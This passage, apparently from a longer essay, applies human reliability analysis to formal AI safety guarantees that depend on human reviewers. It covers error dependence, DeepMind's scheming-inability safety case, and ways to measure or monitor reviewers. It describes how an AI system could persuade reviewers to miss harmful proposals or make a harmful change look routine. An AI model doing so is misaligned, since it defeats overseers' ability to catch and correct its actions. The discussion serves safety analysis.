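HRA is of little use for modeling attackers because it deals with people who mean well. An operator may slip at any time, but an attacker looks for the moment when the system is weakest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws on fault trees and event trees to study AI-assisted cyberattacks. In such a model, the probability of each step depends partly on the attacker's choices, which an average error rate does not describe.

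Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behavior. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism, which means listing the things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. For a car approaching a pedestrian at the curb, the list might be that the pedestrian waits, walks out or runs out. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe in all three cases.

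They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification for *n* steps within the model. The real system should then meet it with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

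The formula is fine, but it requires a value for ε. If a step depends on a person, setting that value requires knowing how often people do something the model rules out, which is at least as hard to measure as a human error probability (HEP).

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system must predict the world well to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but an auditor cannot check a prediction method inside a neural network, and an AI system can do harm by accident without predicting anything well.

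The most convincing defense of such guarantees is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Defenders of human reliability analysis (HRA) make the same argument for estimating the probability of crew error. In both fields, though, writing an assumption down does not make it more accurate.

### AI risk assessments that count on people

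Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, agree that a proof would be the most dependable assurance, but offer a version of PRA for systems that have none. A modern AI model has no pumps or valves whose failure rates an assessor could combine. Its developers also keep changing it, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Assessors using the adapted method therefore place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

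Bands that wide would suit estimates of human error as well, judging by Kirwan's test of HRA methods.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They write that PRA works in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers there can specify the possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. This somewhat overstates what engineers in the older industries could do, since they could list the ways a pump might fail but not every wrong action a crew might take.

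In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine strict guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest. They call for research into provably safe AI so that developers can do the same. They also criticize published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook dependencies between events. In HRA, the choice of dependence level could change a result about thirtyfold.

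Independence matters even more when the calculation combines a person with an AI system. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. He argues that researchers should assess the person and the AI together, since an accident requires both to miss the same hazard. If a person misses 20% of hazards and the AI independently misses 30%, he calculates that both miss 6%. If the person is tired and misses half, both miss 15%.

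This multiplication is correct only if the AI is as good at catching the hazards people miss as it is at catching the others. Radpour's reason for expecting this is that AI doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers, but he doesn't measure it. He also warns that human and AI errors become correlated when people defer to the AI.

His calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning. If they acted on only half, 13% of hazards would get through instead of 6%. If they relied on the AI so much that their own miss rate doubled to 40%, 12% would get through. Both figures are still lower than the 20% for a person working alone, and the AI would stop being useful only if the person's own miss rate rose above two thirds. Radpour's conclusion that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer is therefore much better supported than the 6% figure.

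Many researchers who study people working with AI assume that human and AI errors are independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes this as an idealized setting in which neither side sees the other's output before deciding. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends the assumption for easy cases, in which human mistakes are rare and mostly random, but adds that the result can change substantially if people and the model share systematic weaknesses. Neither condition fits safety review very well, because a reviewer has to look at the AI system's output and the harmful proposals that get through are unlikely to be the easy cases.

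A developer can at least test how much an assumed human rate matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in an American food assistance program. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When the researchers lowered the reviewers' rate to 60%, AI-only review met the program's target in 17 jurisdictions, and a combination of AI and ordinary review met it in 24.

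However, they changed only one rate at a time. When both rates are 80%, the program corrects 64% of the detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces this to 48%, and lowering both reduces it to 36%. A complicated payment could easily be harder for both the AI and the reviewer, which would lower both rates together.

### Human oversight in a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in which it argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

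Part of DeepMind's argument depends on a claim about people, that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the stealthiest people to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model was not that stealthy.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for weaknesses in this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy a model or had only published it as research.

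DeepMind's safety case relies on oversight but does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It also gives no evidence of how well reviewers perform. A human reliability analyst would have had to settle these points before choosing a nominal human error probability.

Barrett and colleagues also doubt that an AI system resembles an employee. It works faster and can produce more than people can check. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. If the model helps write the software that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent of the model. DeepMind had listed some of these problems but not resolved them.

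The historical examples that Barrett and colleagues give as evidence that severe harm can get past ordinary oversight without any stealth are less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a software error. But they define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half that financial threshold. CrowdStrike's update does qualify, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. It shows that a single approved change can do great damage even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewers.

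DeepMind did not quantify how reliable oversight is, so there is no human error probability (HEP) to correct. Turning the argument into a quantitative guarantee would require one.

### A bound that depends on a reviewer

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to a company's software, and a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. The system proposes a harmful action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and the reviewer misses 1 harmful proposal in 100. The probability that a task ends in a harmful action is

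0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

A verifier could prove that the probability of a harmful action is at most 1 in 100,000 per task, provided that neither rate is higher than stated. If the company runs a million tasks a year, it should expect up to ten harmful actions a year.

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer who also misses 1 in 100. If the reviewers are independent, the bound falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0000001. Under THERP's high dependence, the second reviewer misses about half of what the first one missed, so the bound falls only by about half, to 0.000005.

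Dalrymple and colleagues also make independence a condition for multiplying failure rates. Without it, a verifier can prove only that two reviewers together miss no more than one reviewer alone, so the bound would stay at 0.00001.

Researchers can measure how far errors overlap. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between the correct answers of any two AI models was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and an AI model.

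These correlations can be compared with THERP's levels. If two reviewers have the same miss rate *N* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the second misses what the first missed with a probability of

*N* + *r* × (1 − *N*).

THERP's formulas have the same form, with an *r* of 0.05 for low dependence, 0.14 for moderate and 0.5 for high. So in this test, a person and an AI model were between moderate and high dependence, and two AI models were above high. In the software example, a correlation of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.000003, and 0.75 gives 0.0000075. The correlations may differ for code, or for reviewers who rarely make mistakes, but they are a better starting point than assuming independence.

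A common cause of failure can defeat even a large group of reviewers. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which three AI reviewers decided by majority. The group normally failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks, but it failed on 99.6% when a fault affected the observations all three relied on.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about code. An AI reviewer that sees only the code can check it for consistency but cannot tell whether the code does what somebody wanted. If the reviewer and the model that wrote the code belong to the same family, they probably have the same blind spots. A written specification gives the reviewer something separate to compare the code with.

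The bound can be wrong for a single reviewer too. Suppose the company measured the reviewer's miss rate by planting 1,000 harmful proposals among the ordinary ones. The reviewer caught all 980 that were obvious but missed 10 of the 20 that were subtle, so the measured rate is 1 in 100.

But the developers have trained the AI system not to make obviously harmful proposals, so the ones it still makes, in 1 of 1,000 tasks, are nearly all subtle. The reviewer misses half of those, and the probability of a harmful action is

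0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

This is 50 times the bound, or 500 harmful actions a year instead of ten. The company correctly measured and multiplied the two rates, but they describe different sets of proposals. The verifier cannot detect the problem because the world model contains a single miss rate for all harmful proposals, so the proof can be valid at each step and still start from the wrong number.

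| Assumption about review | Probability of a harmful action per task |
|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers who each miss 1 in 100 | 0.0000001 |
| Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 | 0.000003 |
| Two reviewers with high dependence | 0.000005 |
| One reviewer who misses 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |
| One reviewer who misses half | 0.0005 |
| No reviewer | 0.001 |

### How an AI system can change the reviewer's error rate

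Unlike a pump, an AI system can talk the person reviewing its work out of checking it, so the reviewer's miss rate depends partly on the system.

It can do this by persuasion. Barrett and colleagues report that in one of DeepMind's tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection. If a system could talk the software reviewer out of 35% of correct objections, the reviewer's miss rate would rise from 1% to 36%, and the probability of a harmful action from 0.00001 to 0.00036. At 56%, that probability would be 0.00056. Barrett and colleagues consider this a real route to sabotage, but note that time pressure and weak oversight could also explain the results. Trained reviewers who expect manipulation might do better.

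People may also rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. According to Radpour, more than 30% of the researchers surveyed for the laboratory study had moderate to high trust in suggestions from current AI models, although the models had missed over 30% of the hazards. This is only indirect evidence, because stated trust is not an error rate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on oversight and concluded that people often fail to notice a system's errors and sometimes add their own. Gaube and colleagues are most concerned about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

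Working with AI can also make people more reliable. Radpour cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for the task in question.

The effect of volume is the easiest to overlook. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI system's proposals is harmful, and a reviewer who checks 50 proposals a day, with about ten minutes for each, misses 1% of the harmful ones. The company then speeds up the system to 500 proposals a day, so the reviewer has one minute for each and misses 10%. The probability of a harmful action per task rises tenfold, but the expected number of harmful actions per day rises a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05. These miss rates are invented, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that companies will add reviewers as fast as AI output grows. They also expect people to scrutinize the system less as they come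 to trust it, so a miss rate measured in the first month may be too low by the end of the year.

A human reliability analyst could treat time pressure and misplaced trust as performance shaping factors. In a reactor, however, these conditions do not adapt to the operator. If developers train an AI system on whether reviewers approve its proposals, they reward it for anything that wins approval, including an explanation that makes a harmful change look routine.

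### What carries over from HRA

The methods of human reliability analysis apply to AI safety better than its numbers do. One useful method is breaking review into steps, because noticing a problem doesn't by itself prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must both understand that action is necessary and be able to take it. Suppose a reviewer notices 99% of harmful proposals, rejects 98% of those, and makes 97% of the rejections in time. About 6% of harmful proposals still take effect, though a test of detection alone would measure a miss rate of 1%.

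ATHEANA's search for situations in which the wrong action seems right would also help. A developer could ask what would make a harmful proposal look harmless, such as a misleading summary or a test that passes for the wrong reason, and then test real reviewers under those conditions. A miss rate averaged over all conditions would hide the dangerous ones, as it would have hidden the effect of the misleading panel at Halden.

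The error rates themselves do not apply to AI safety guarantees, because THERP's nominal HEPs are for trained staff in a control room that seldom changes. Chatbot users may have no training and no procedure to follow, and some may be ill, very young or trying to cause harm. A company can select and train its reviewers, which makes them more like a reactor crew, but it cannot select or train pedestrians. Even trained reviewers may have no written rule for recognizing a harmful proposal, and the system they review may change every few months.

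Reviewers do their work far more often than reactor crews face accidents, so a company can measure some of their error rates. It could plant harmful proposals in the normal queue and count how many get through. If reviewers caught 300 in a row, that would support a miss rate below 0.01. If the staff review 10,000 proposals a day and one in 100 is planted, the company would have 300 results in three days and 3,000 in a month. It could then compare miss rates for short and long proposals, or for the start and end of a shift.

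The planted proposals still have to resemble the real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Reviewers who see several planted proposals a day may also stay more alert than they would if harmful proposals were very rare. Measurement is therefore most useful for common, well-understood kinds of harm and least useful for the unfamiliar kinds that a guarantee is supposed to rule out.

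### Four ways to treat people in a guarantee

Suppose the software company wants to guarantee a probability of at most 0.00001 per task. It could measure its reviewers, assume the worst about people, leave the reviewers out of the calculation, or monitor them while the system is in use.

| Treatment | Bound per task | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate with its upper bound | 0.000017 | Repeated testing, and a wrong result if real proposals are harder than planted ones |
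| Worst-case behavior | 0.001 or higher | A guarantee too weak to use, or a system too restricted to be useful |
| No credit for review | 0.001 | The AI system has to become 100 times safer by itself |
| Assumed miss rate of 0.01, monitored in use | 0.00001 while the assumption holds | A safe fallback, and harm before anyone notices a change |

A company can measure how often reviewers miss harmful proposals by planting some for them to review. If they miss 10 of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 0.017, which gives a risk of 0.000017 per task. This bound accounts for chance in the sample but not for differences between planted and real proposals. If the company allowed for a tenfold error, as Kirwan's results would suggest, it would raise the measured miss rate from 0.01 to 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.0001 per task. It would also have to keep writing convincing harmful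 proposals and repeat the test whenever the model, the staff or the workload changed.

Under **worst-case assumptions**, also called the nondeterministic approach, the verifier has to cover everything a person might do. If that includes approving every proposal, review doesn't reduce the risk and the bound is 0.001. If it includes users who try to obtain harmful proposals, the system may produce far more than one harmful proposal in 1,000, which would break even that bound. A self-driving car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could hardly drive past parked cars, because someone might step out from between them.

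The developer can make the set of behaviors smaller, but each exclusion assumes that people will never behave that way. Some of these assumptions are very safe, such as that no pedestrian runs faster than 13 meters a second. The assumption that reviewers never miss more than half of the harmful proposals is much less safe, because it depends on their attention and judgment rather than on a physical limit.

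A guarantee that gives no credit for human review does not depend on anyone catching a mistake, but the AI system has to meet the target unaided. To show by testing that the system makes fewer than one harmful proposal in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 tasks without a harmful proposal. A proof might be practical for a narrow device. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would be safe in that respect even if nobody reviewed the orders.

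One disadvantage is that dismissing all the reviewers would not change the bound, so a manager who looks only at the bound could dismiss them. This treatment also covers only people who fail to help, so the developer still has to consider users and attackers who make the system more dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if it is. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The software company could plant 20 harmful proposals a day and suspend the AI system if reviewers miss too many.

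This would quickly reveal a large change. If the miss rate rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the reviewers would miss about ten planted proposals on the first day. If it rose to 0.02, the company would need about 1,000 planted proposals, or 50 days, to be reasonably sure of the change. That delay is tolerable, since the bound would be off by only a factor of two.

Monitoring has limits too. A company can suspend a program that edits software, but a self-driving car in traffic needs a backup that can stop it safely. Staff also cannot watch everything. Xiao and colleagues describe AI systems that look for signs of fatigue and overload in operators. Such a system could help by monitoring the reviewers, but it and the system under review might fail together if both came from the same family of models.

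The best choice depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. For a faulty software change that the company can reverse within minutes, a measured miss rate with continued monitoring is probably good enough, and leaving the reviewers out of the guarantee would ignore a useful safeguard. If one missed proposal could kill many people, monitoring may reveal the problem too late, and the measured rate could be wrong by a factor of 50. In that case the guarantee should hold even if the reviewers catch nothing, though the company should still employ them.
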